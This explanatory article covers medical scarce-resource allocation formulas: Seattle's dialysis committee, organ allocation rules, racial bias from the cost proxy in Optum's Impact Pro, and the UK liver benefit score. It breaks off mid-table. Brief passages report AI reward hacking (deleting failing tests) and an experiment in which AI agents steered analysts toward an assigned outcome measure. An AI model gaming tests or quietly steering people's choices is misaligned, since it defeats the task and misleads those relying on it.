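# Scarce-resource allocation algorithms in medicine and what their failures teach

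## How medicine allocates scarce resources by formula

Scarce-resource allocation algorithms in medicine are fixed rules for deciding who receives a treatment first when there is not enough for everyone. Hospitals, transplant networks and governments use them for donor organs, ventilators, vaccine doses and extra nursing care. Each rule, or allocation formula, turns facts about a person (such as a blood test result, age or months on a waiting list) into a score or tier that determines who gets the first offer. Organs are the standard example because they are always in short supply. UNOS's *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) reports a record 49,064 US transplants in 2025, with more than 100,000 people still waiting. UNOS is a nonprofit contractor to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US organ allocation policy.

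### The Seattle committee

Doctors once decided privately who would get scarce treatment, but in Seattle in the early 1960s a committee of citizens chose who would get dialysis. Belding Scribner, a professor of medicine at the University of Washington, had devised a U-shaped tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that a dialysis machine could clean the blood twice a week for years. Chronic kidney failure had been fatal until then. The treatment cost $15,000 a year per patient, and the new Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had room for ten people in a two-year trial.

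Alexander (1962), reporting for *Life* magazine, described how patients were selected for dialysis in two stages. A board of physicians first removed anyone medically or psychiatrically unsuitable. Seven volunteers appointed by the county medical society then chose among the remaining patients. The volunteers were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a union leader and a surgeon, and they had no guidelines. "We really dumped it on them," one of their medical advisers said afterwards. One member had at first refused to serve because he did not choose to play God, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death*.

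The seven members considered drawing straws but decided against it. They agreed to weigh age, sex, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and future potential, but never decided how much each should count. In their own accounts, the lawyer considered a person's contribution to society, the minister favoured parents of young children, and the union leader looked for willpower and some religion but did not care about job or wealth. In a meeting that Alexander reconstructed from their memories, the surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of character, and the union leader argued that a widow with three children could remarry more easily than a widow with six. The members relied on case histories from the patients' own physicians, some of whom wrote better than others.

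Ross (2012), in *God Panels and the History of Hemodialysis in America*, writes that the committee adopted "social worth" as its primary criterion and that bioethicists condemned the practice as discriminatory. Alexander's interviews suggest instead that each member applied a private standard. In either case, the lasting criticism was that middle-class people were choosing people like themselves.

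Yet the committee turned few people away. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the centre, estimates that it saw 80 medically suitable candidates between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60 (*UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, University of Washington Magazine). Most of the rationing had happened earlier, in the medical screening. Kidney disease killed about 100,000 Americans a year, and by Alexander's account only one in 50 of them counted as a suitable candidate. Some of the grounds for exclusion were not really medical. The doctors advised against taking children partly because a place for a child would mean rejecting somebody's father or mother. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that no medical criterion for allocation is free of values, and Seattle's screening supports their claim.

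The committee's work ended because Congress agreed in 1972 to pay for dialysis for nearly everyone with kidney failure. Funding of this kind can't end a shortage of donor livers or hearts, so the need to choose among transplant patients continued.

### Why rules replaced private judgement

*The trials and tribulations of liver allocation* (Lee, Johnston and Oniscu, 2020) describes how hospital teams at first used their own judgement to decide who received the livers they recovered, relying on rough signs of need such as admission to intensive care. As the operation became safer, demand soared, and there were accusations of bias and of patients getting places on the list in return for donations. In the United States, the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made donor organs a national asset and made it a crime to pay for them. New regional networks then set out to replace individual physicians'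 judgement with open, evidence-based algorithms.

Speed and scale both favoured the switch from committees to formulas. A donor heart lasts four to six hours outside the body, which leaves no time for a committee to meet, and no committee could compare thousands of candidates afresh for every donor. *How Organ Allocation Works*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, describes a computer system that first filters out candidates who cannot match the donor, for instance by blood type or body size, and then ranks the rest.

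Consistency also mattered. A transplant rule in the Federal Register (1998) required the OPTN to write common criteria so that every centre would list patients with essentially the same medical need in the same way. A written rule can also be inspected. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation of organs* requires periodic review of each organ's policy, measures of how well the policy meets its goals, and data on patients whose urgency was misclassified. Nobody could have audited the Seattle committee this way, because its members were anonymous and would not disclose how many patients they had considered.

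The same regulation calls for priorities to be expressed, as far as possible, in "objective and measurable medical criteria." That preference is easy to defend after Seattle, but it leads designers to use whatever measurements exist, even though what a laboratory can measure is not the same as what matters about a patient.

### What a rule can aim at

Persad and colleagues sort eight simple principles into four groups: treating people equally, favouring the worst off, maximising total benefit, and promoting or rewarding usefulness to society. Seattle's social worth criterion was a loose version of usefulness. Planners still use a narrower version in emergencies, when they put the workers who make a vaccine near the front of the queue for it. Most arguments about organs concern the other three groups, which can easily favour different patients when, for example, three people all match one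 donor liver.

| Patient | Age | Expected survival without the liver | Expected survival with it | Years gained | Months waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 1 month | 6 years | about 6 | 2 |
| B | 44 | 2 years | 19 years | 17 | 5 |
| C | 23 | 3 years | 13 years | 10 | 14 |

If the liver goes to the patient who will die soonest without it, A gets it. If it goes to the patient who would gain the most years of life, B does. Equal chances could mean a lottery, with a one-in-three chance for each patient, or a queue, which favors C, who has waited longest. Priority for the worst off favors A if that means the sickest today, and C if it means the person who has lived the fewest years so far.

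Each allocation rule faces a serious objection. Need alone takes no account of what happens after the operation, so a team may give a liver to somebody who is unlikely to survive long. Persad and colleagues call sickest-first allocation inherently flawed under lasting scarcity, because patients who are less sick now will be just as sick later, when there may be no liver for them. Counting years of benefit leaves out who receives them. A lottery is hard to corrupt but gives the same chance to a person who would gain 40 years and a person who would gain four months. Queues favor people who hear about treatment early and can travel. Lee and colleagues also report that time on the US liver transplant list did not correlate with deaths on it, which makes waiting time a poor guide to who is in danger. Strict priority for the youngest would send organs to infants ahead of adolescents, which strikes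 most people as wrong.

Philosophers and regulators have not agreed on how to rank patients, and in practice nearly every formula is a compromise between principles. Persad and colleagues would favour people aged roughly 15 to 40, with allowance for prognosis. US regulations rank candidates from most to least urgent, but the same section also requires the OPTN to avoid futile transplants. The OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution* includes both utility, the greatest net benefit to the community, and equity, a fair pattern in who receives that benefit.

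### The parts of a formula

Suppose a hospital's intended aim is to gain the most extra years of life from each liver. The designers cannot observe future years, so they need a target variable, a measurable quantity for the formula to predict or score. If their records are reliable for only one year after a transplant, survival during that year is the natural choice. On that target, A gains eleven months, while B and C gain nothing because they would live through the year without a transplant. The liver therefore goes to A, who would gain the fewest years of life overall.

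Inputs are the facts that go into the formula, and weights set how much each one counts. No medical finding settles which weights are right, and the choice can change who ranks first. If each year gained and each month waited earns one point, C ranks first with 24 points, ahead of B with 22 and A with 8. If each year gained earns two points instead, B ranks first with 39 points to C's 34.

Thresholds cut a continuous quantity into groups. An age limit of 60 would remove A before any scoring began, much as Seattle's limit of 45 removed older patients. Thresholds can also discard information. The Child-Turcotte-Pugh classification, a grading of liver disease that entered US allocation in 1997, did not distinguish between levels of bilirubin (a pigment that builds up when the liver fails) above 3 milligrams per decilitre.

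An exception is a request to give a patient a higher priority than the formula assigns, usually because the formula doesn't account for some aspect of the disease. US liver policy adds exception points for some cancer patients for this reason.

Human override happens after the formula has ranked the candidates, and some of it is lawful and intended. A transplant team may decline an organ, which is then offered to the next candidate, and teams differ greatly in how often they accept. ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026) cites a large study that found a 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients received a kidney, partly because some surgeons accept more difficult kidneys. Lee and colleagues remark that allocation schemes are really "offering" systems, which seems right.

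Other overrides bypass the waiting list. Wilkerson (2025), chair of the OPTN group studying the problem, reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that allocation out of sequence rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. Some skipping may save organs that would otherwise go to waste, but *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, relays a finding from *The New York Times* that favouritism and convenience explain part of the rise. The OPTN's board was still discussing remedies in April 2026 (OPTN, 2026).

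Designers set a formula's weights in one of two ways. In a hand-written rule, such as a table that awards points for waiting time, a committee chooses the weights. In a fitted statistical model, software calculates the weights that would best have predicted some outcome in past records. The model for end-stage liver disease (MELD), which the United States adopted for liver allocation in 2002, is a fitted model that originally used three blood tests to predict death within three months. Fitted models still depend on judgement, because somebody chooses the outcome and the records. The US liver, heart and lung rules, the UK liver score, the usual ventilator triage scores and Stanford University's first COVID-19 vaccine list are all simple statistics or point tables, not modern AI.

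### Proxies, calibration and discrimination

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of one that is hard to measure. Creatinine, a waste product of muscle that laboratories measure in blood, is a proxy for how well the kidneys work. The outcome a score predicts can also be a proxy, and the usual checks on the score do not show whether it is a poor one.

Suppose a score gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death within a year and another 100 a 40% risk. If 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second die within the year, the score is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted number of deaths in each group matches the observed number.

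Discrimination is how well a score ranks people who have an outcome above those who do not. The usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly picked patient who died had a higher score than a randomly picked survivor, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, 40 of the 50 people who died had the high score, as did 60 of the 150 survivors. The person who died therefore has the higher score with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two tie with probability 0.44, and half of that counts, so the AUC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

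The two properties are independent. Doubling every prediction, to 20% and 80%, leaves the AUC at 0.70 but makes the score badly calibrated. A score can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated within a group. If the high-risk half contains 50 women and 50 men, its 40 deaths might be 30 women and 10 men. The real risks are then 60% for the women and 20% for the men, but a formula that uses this score would rank them equally.

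Suppose the hospital records only the deaths that happen on its wards, so that ward deaths are a proxy for all deaths. If another 15 people in the low-risk half die at home, the true risk there is 25%, yet the score still appears perfectly calibrated at 10%. Calibration and AUC can't reveal that the designers picked the wrong target variable, because both only compare the score with that target.

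### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people or systems gain by scoring well on it. A doctor's decision to use an aggressive treatment is decent evidence that the patient is very ill, but it becomes weaker evidence once the treatment also moves the patient up a waiting list. The ethics paper in OPTN (2018) examines the use of unnecessary medical interventions to raise a candidate's priority. Persad and colleagues report that some transplant centres altered or misrepresented their patients' condition to obtain organs. Alexander noticed the incentive in Seattle before there was any formula to exploit, writing that a candidate would do well to father many children and throw away all his money before falling ill.

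Specification gaming means scoring well on the written objective in a way that defeats its purpose. AI researchers use the term for trained systems, and also call it reward hacking. For example, a program rewarded for passing a set of software tests may learn to delete the tests it fails. A centre that gives a stable patient a needless treatment to gain priority is doing something similar, though it knows the rule's purpose. Specification gaming refers to the behaviour of whoever is being scored, while Goodhart's law describes what happens to the measure. A formula can also go wrong without either, as it did when the imaginary hospital counted only first-year survival and gave its liver to the patient with the least to gain.

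## Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need: the US care-management score

A commercial score that US hospitals use to allot extra nursing care failed in much the same way as the imaginary hospital's liver rule. It predicted its target variable well, but the target was the wrong one. The scarce resource is a place in a "high-risk care management" programme, which health systems run for patients with complex needs. The programme provides a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Places are few because the staff are expensive, so health systems rely on software to pick out candidates.

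In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) analyzed one of the most widely used of these scores. They did not name it, but it was Impact Pro, from Optum, the business services arm of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, tools of this kind, including Impact Pro, together score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

### How the score worked

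Impact Pro used a year of each patient's insurance claims data to predict their total medical spending in the following year. The inputs were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race.

The health system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied applied two thresholds to the score. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information from the patients' records and had to consider whether the programme would help.

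### From benefit to need, and from need to cost

The aim was to give places in the programme to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it, and nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, which lets them forecast need instead of estimating the programme's causal effect.

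That assumption can fail. A very ill patient whose doctors already manage the illness well may gain little from a nurse's phone calls, while a less ill patient with neglected diabetes may gain a great deal. Obermeyer and colleagues took the assumption as given and criticized the next step, the use of cost as a stand-in for need.

Need has no single measurement, so the developer used next year's spending as a proxy for it. This was a reasonable choice because sicker patients receive more care on average, which makes cost and need highly correlated. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost summarizes a person's needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and can be used without cleaning. Optum was also following industry practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their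 accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools.

Even a hospital whose only aim was to save money should predict avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays, rather than total costs. The best argument for predicting total costs is that the programme was partly meant to save money, and a hospital may be able to save most on the patients with the largest future bills. But according to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues review, care management does not lower spending overall. It mainly prevents the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and it raises spending on primary care and help at home. It can't reduce the large bill of a stable patient on a very expensive drug.

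### Equal scores, unequal illness

The researchers had access to the score's inputs, its predictions, its target variable and the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, all under contracts in which the hospital shared the financial risk of their care. They mainly compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the results.

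Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Because this count treats mild and severe cases alike, the researchers also compared blood tests and blood pressure readings. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 millimetres of mercury higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers did not count deaths in this sample, but they estimate from earlier trials and long-term studies that differences of this size go with differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

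The same score looked fair when judged by cost, the quantity it predicted, because it was well calibrated by race. At the median score, Black patients had medical costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients had $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

Cost understated Black patients' illness because hospitals and doctors spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers also held the particular illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist care and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if treatment often came late.

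Comparing average costs and scores would not have revealed any of this, because Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores. But they were also much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2, and the extra spending was too small to reflect that difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell from their data why spending differed. They point to research on how problems with transport, childcare and time off work keep poorer patients away from doctors, even when they have insurance. They also point to research on distrust of the health system and physicians' perceptions of Black patients. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when assigned a Black doctor.

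### Why accuracy on cost produced bias on health

The bias was a consequence of predicting cost accurately. With C for next year's cost and R for the score, calibration by race is:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White]

Suppose, using invented figures, that each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to spending on a White patient and $1,600 to spending on a Black patient. An accurate forecast of $8,000 would then fit a White patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. If the model gave the same score to a White patient and a Black patient with five conditions each, its cost forecast would be wrong for at least one of them.

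Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent this, because past spending carries the same information. Of two patients with five conditions each, one might have cost $10,000 last year and the other $8,000. Past spending predicts future spending well, so a model fitted to cost ranks the second patient lower without any record of either patient's race.

The example also suggests a partial remedy, which is to leave out some inputs. If the model had only the diagnoses, it would give both patients the same score, and its cost forecasts would be too high for one and too low for the other. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a condition under which discarding an input helps. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy that the model learns to predict, X the inputs it already has and Z a further input. Suppose that among people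 who are alike in X, a higher Z goes with a higher Y′ but with a lower Y, or has no relation to Y. Then leaving Z out reduces the model's average squared error on Y, provided that the prediction is linear in Z. Designers usually have no data on Y, which is why they used a proxy, so they have to argue for the condition from what they know about how patients come to receive care.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried the idea on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which preserves the statistical patterns of the real records. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. They then counted how many of the patients each model would have enrolled had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients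 at every programme size, and also more Black patients.

Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, report no such bias in a cost-predicting score. Both are actuaries at Milliman and were testing their own firm's product. Their two Medicare models leave out past costs and make little use of procedure codes. The age-matched sample had 135,247 Black people and the same number of White people. Among those in the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients had 21.5 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 21.7.

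Rode and Leida credit the choice of inputs, which fits the reasoning above, but their figures allow another explanation. Black people in the sample cost more on average than White people ($978 a month against $915) while having almost the same number of conditions, so the spending gap that caused the bias at Obermeyer's hospital does not appear in their averages. They also counted only conditions recorded in insurance claims, and they acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could hide a bias.

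### Changing the target variable

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on program places in two ways. The better-known but weaker estimate comes from a simulation. Black patients made up 17.7% of the group above the 97th percentile. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

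The paper's abstract presents this as the result of remedying the disparity, but no hospital could have produced that list, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was supposed to forecast. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never moved up.

The second estimate came from models that a developer could build in practice. The researchers trained three models on the same kind of data, without race, and changed only the target variable, or label. They trained each model on two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest. They recorded what share of all costs and illnesses came from the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

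| Target variable | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. Obermeyer and colleagues call the original model's error label-choice bias, meaning the difference between an ideal prediction of what matters and the prediction of a model trained on whatever label is available.

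"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" describes the three models' predictive performance as notably similar. That seems a little generous, and it undersells the paper's case. The patients the chronic-conditions model picked had 41% more of those conditions than the patients the total-cost model picked, so total cost was a worse target for finding sick people of any race. A hospital that wanted to save money by preventing expensive emergencies would have found more of them by predicting avoidable cost instead, and its top group would have been 21% Black.

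*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reaches the same ranking of targets through a statistical check. When high-risk patients were identified by predicted cost, its measure differed between Black and White patients, but there was no detectable difference when they were identified by predicted chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained whichever target the researchers used.

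### Optum's defence and the doctors' decisions

In a statement that Morse prints in full in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Optum welcomed the finding that its model was "highly predictive of cost" but called the researchers' conclusions misleading. The company argued that hospitals should use the score as one piece of information among many, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

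The hospital's enrolment records provide a test of that argument. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with a simulation that kept the same enrolment rate at each score but picked patients at random, which would have given a Black share of 18.3%. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate the correction, since the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.83 in the paper's own test).

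Doctors could have chosen patients much better without any change to the score. If they had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% of enrolled patients would have been Black. The enrolled patients would also have accounted for 6.4% of all active chronic conditions in the sample. The patients actually enrolled accounted for 3.3%, about the same as under random choice.

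The doctors were not to blame for all of this. Eligibility also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended and whether the patient had been continuously insured, and doctors may have considered facts missing from the records, such as who was willing to take part. The system also never prompted doctors to consider sick patients whose low past spending had put them below the referral threshold, the 55th percentile. Still, hospitals could not have relied on clinical judgement to correct the score.

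### The repair

Optum cooperated more in private than its statement suggests. The researchers contacted the company after finishing their analysis, and it repeated the work on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients.

The two teams then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the model's inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This result came from development work, and the researchers, who were working with the company unpaid, hoped to put a better version into a future release.

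According to Government Technology, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019 to demand that the company either show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

A count of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it is also a proxy, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) trained one model on recorded diabetes diagnoses and another on blood test results, then used each to choose 10% of people without a diagnosis for testing. Among non-white participants, the model trained on recorded diagnoses caught 32% of undiagnosed cases, while the model trained on blood tests caught 89%. Among white participants, both models caught the same share.

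Much of that gain came from testing many more people. The second model selected 74% of the non-white participants without a diabetes diagnosis, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of them had blood sugar in the diabetic range. But undiagnosed diabetes was more common among non-white participants (2.6%, compared with 0.7% among white participants), and a model trained on diagnoses could not easily learn that.

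### Hospital revenue and COVID-19 relief

The US government made the same substitution in 2020, when it used hospitals' past income as a proxy for their need for pandemic relief. According to HHS's *CARES Act Provider Relief Fund*, the health department divided $50 billion among providers in proportion to their 2018 patient revenue. Kakani and colleagues (2020), a team that included Obermeyer, examined the effect across 3,124 counties in a research letter in *JAMA*. SouthGATV's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests* reports that disproportionately Black counties received $126 more per resident than others, yet had a heavier COVID-19 burden than other counties with the same funding. The department replied that using revenue had let it pay out $62 billion in 40 days, and that other approaches would have taken much longer. Speed is a serious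 defence in an emergency, but a weaker one for later payments. Obermeyer complained that a separate fund for rural areas also relied on revenue or on substitutes such as bed numbers, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*. The letter mostly used payments estimated from the formula, whereas Buxbaum and Rak (2021), in *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds*, looked at the actual payments to 2,709 hospitals. They found that hospitals in areas with a very high share of Black residents got more money, while those in areas with a very high share of Hispanic residents got less or no more than others. They too recommend giving past revenue less weight. An older subsidy, which provides $24 billion a year to hospitals with many low-income patients, has a similar flaw. It depends largely on how much care those patients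 use, according to Schpero and Chatterjee (2022) in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*.

### Care-management scores in 2025 and 2026

ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology, found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The share using it to identify high-risk outpatients, as Impact Pro did, rose by nine percentage points.

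In 2024, 82% of hospitals checked these tools for accuracy and 74% checked them for bias, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025). Models for outpatient follow-up get less scrutiny than clinical ones, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The result of a check also depends on what the hospital compares. Impact Pro would have passed an accuracy test and a racial bias test that compared predicted costs with actual costs.

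Federal rules have a related weakness. A 2024 regulation, described by Fierce Healthcare, requires hospitals and insurers to assess whether their patient-care algorithms use information related to race, sex, age or disability. Impact Pro used age and sex, so the rule would have covered it, but a hospital checking whether race was an input would have found that it wasn't. Courts have since struck down parts of the regulation and left others in force, as Hylant's *Key Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Provisions Permanently Vacated Following Court Rulings* (2026) explains.

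Some health systems have moved away from predicting cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a score at the University of California, Davis, that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or emergency visit within 12 months. The team selected the score's 31 inputs from 215 candidates. Care managers and primary care doctors review the patients who score above a threshold, which depends on how many people the staff can contact.

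Changing the target did not by itself make the score fair. In data on 114,311 people, the model underpredicted hospitalisation for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients relative to White patients, and for people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods. The Davis score had a better target than Impact Pro but was badly calibrated by race, whereas Impact Pro had been well calibrated for its own target. Hospital visits also still measure use of care, so the score can miss sick people who stay at home.

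*A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* presents Franklin, a model that predicts spending on Medicare beneficiaries far more accurately than the HCC formula used for comparison. Franklin puts 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted cost, very close to the actual shares, while HCC puts 10.1% and 12.2% there. This makes Franklin better for adjusting payments to expected spending. But if a hospital used it to find patients in need, the extra accuracy would move more Black and Hispanic patients to the bottom of the list, and cost data alone could not show whether they were healthier or simply getting less care.

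Analysts have also begun to ask language models to write such predictors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a problem in the step from benefit to need. A hospital wants to know how a patient would fare without the programme, but its records of past participants show how they fared with it. If the programme helped, those patients look healthier than they would have been without it, and a model trained on their records will rank similar patients too low. One solution is to train only on people who were not in the programme, which works if the inputs capture everything that influenced both enrolment and health. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked for the same problem and ruled out a large effect of the programme on their health measures.

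Without a hint in the prompt, none of the first six models that Zhang and Coston tested dealt with this in the healthcare task, and the five newer models did so in 2% of their answers. Another 40% of the newer models' answers mentioned in the explanation that past decisions affect outcomes but didn't account for this in the code. When the prompt plainly described the programme and how the hospital would use the predictions, nearly all the newer models wrote suitable code. Zhang and Coston leave proxies such as cost for later work. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers randomly assigned AI agents an outcome measure to favour, and 92% of the expert analysts working with those agents chose the assigned measure.

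## Counting only five years of benefit: the UK liver score

Since 2018 the UK has allocated many of its donor livers using a formula meant to measure how much each patient would benefit. The hospitals that bought Impact Pro used need as a proxy for benefit, and Optum used cost as a proxy for need. The UK formula's designers wanted to predict how long each patient would live with and without a particular liver, and to offer it to whoever would gain the most time. However, they counted only the first five years, and most of what a young adult gains from a new liver comes later.

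### From local choice to a national ranking

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, launched the National Liver Offering Scheme on 20 March 2018. Before that, the local transplant centre got the first offer of each liver, and its doctors gave it to their sickest patient with a suitable blood group and body size. Most centres judged sickness by UKELD, a score based on a few blood tests, so the new scheme mainly replaced one formula with another.

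NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for transplant staff, describes how statisticians compared three national rules before choosing one. The need rule ranks patients by how soon they would die without a transplant, the utility rule by how long they would live after one, and the benefit rule by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one. The statisticians simulated 2013 under each rule, using that year's 1,287 patient registrations and 629 donor livers.

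| Rule | Deaths, or removals because the patient got worse | Patient-years of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing local system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Allocating by benefit gave the best results, but only by a small margin. It led to the same number of deaths and removals as allocating by need, and 1.4% more patient-years. The patient-year totals average about four years per registration, which suggests that the statisticians counted patient-years over the same five-year period as the score. If so, the comparison left out any benefit after five years.

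The score applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury. If a donor died because the heart stopped, doctors at the closest centre still choose the recipient, as the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) explains. Over the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons carried out 4,924 transplants with livers from the first group of donors and 1,699 with livers from the second, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Children and people with sudden liver failure have priority over everyone on the scored list. Patients with certain rarer conditions are in a separate queue, ordered by waiting time, and a weighted lottery decides which livers go to that queue.

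### What the score measures

The Transplant Benefit Score is the area between two survival curves over five years:

TBS = ∫₀⁵ S_with(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S_without(t) dt

S_with(t) is the predicted chance that the patient will be alive t years after receiving this liver, and S_without(t) is the chance of being alive after t years without a transplant. The area under a survival curve up to five years is the average time a patient can expect to live during those five years. If half of a group of similar patients die after one year and the other half survive all five, the area is three years. The score is in days, so neither area can be larger than about 1,826.

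The score uses 21 facts about the patient, such as age, sex, cause of disease, blood test results and number of tumours, and seven about the donor, such as age, cause of death and history of diabetes. Because the score depends partly on the donor, software recalculates every patient's score for each liver and offers the liver to the patient with the highest score.

The statisticians fitted four models to past records, mostly from 2006 to 2012. Two predict survival on the waiting list, one for patients with liver cancer and one for those without, and the other two predict survival after a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains that doctors had been giving livers to the sickest patients, so these patients' waiting-list records ended just when their risk of death was high. Without a correction, waiting would have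 looked safer than it was. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting, which made the estimates much less certain.

The score's designers chose five years of follow-up because "data were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one, according to their explanation quoted in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues.

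Five years was too short a horizon for survival after a transplant, but it was already longer than the waiting-list data could support. Of 1,029 people who joined the list in 2014–15, 74% had received a transplant within two years and only 5% were still waiting. That left very few people from whom to estimate survival without a transplant in years three to five.

### Why older patients scored higher

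Researchers who ran the score on patients of the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh measured how much age mattered. They used the records of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease who were ill enough to join the waiting list, and filled in the remaining inputs with representative synthetic data. The older and younger groups were equally ill, with a median UKELD of 56 in both. Their median predictions, in days, were very different:

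| | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The scores don't exactly equal the differences between the rows above them, because the median of a set of differences is not the difference between two medians.)

Subtracting the medians gives the older group an advantage of 624 days, and 598 of those days come from the top row, predicted survival without a transplant. The predictions for survival with a new liver are nearly identical because both are close to the ceiling of 1,826 days. NHS Blood and Transplant's May 2020 paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, reports that in more recent data the patient's age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the waiting list but not after a transplant. That is plausible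 over five years, when most recipients of any age are still alive, but almost certainly untrue over thirty years.

The cap can reverse a ranking. Suppose two patients each face a risk of death that stays constant from year to year. A patient with a life expectancy of L years can then expect to live L × (1 − e^(−T/L)) of the next T years.

| | 63-year-old | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy without the liver | 0.8 years | 3 years |
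| Part of it within five years | 292 days | 889 days |
| Life expectancy with the liver | 15 years | 35 years |
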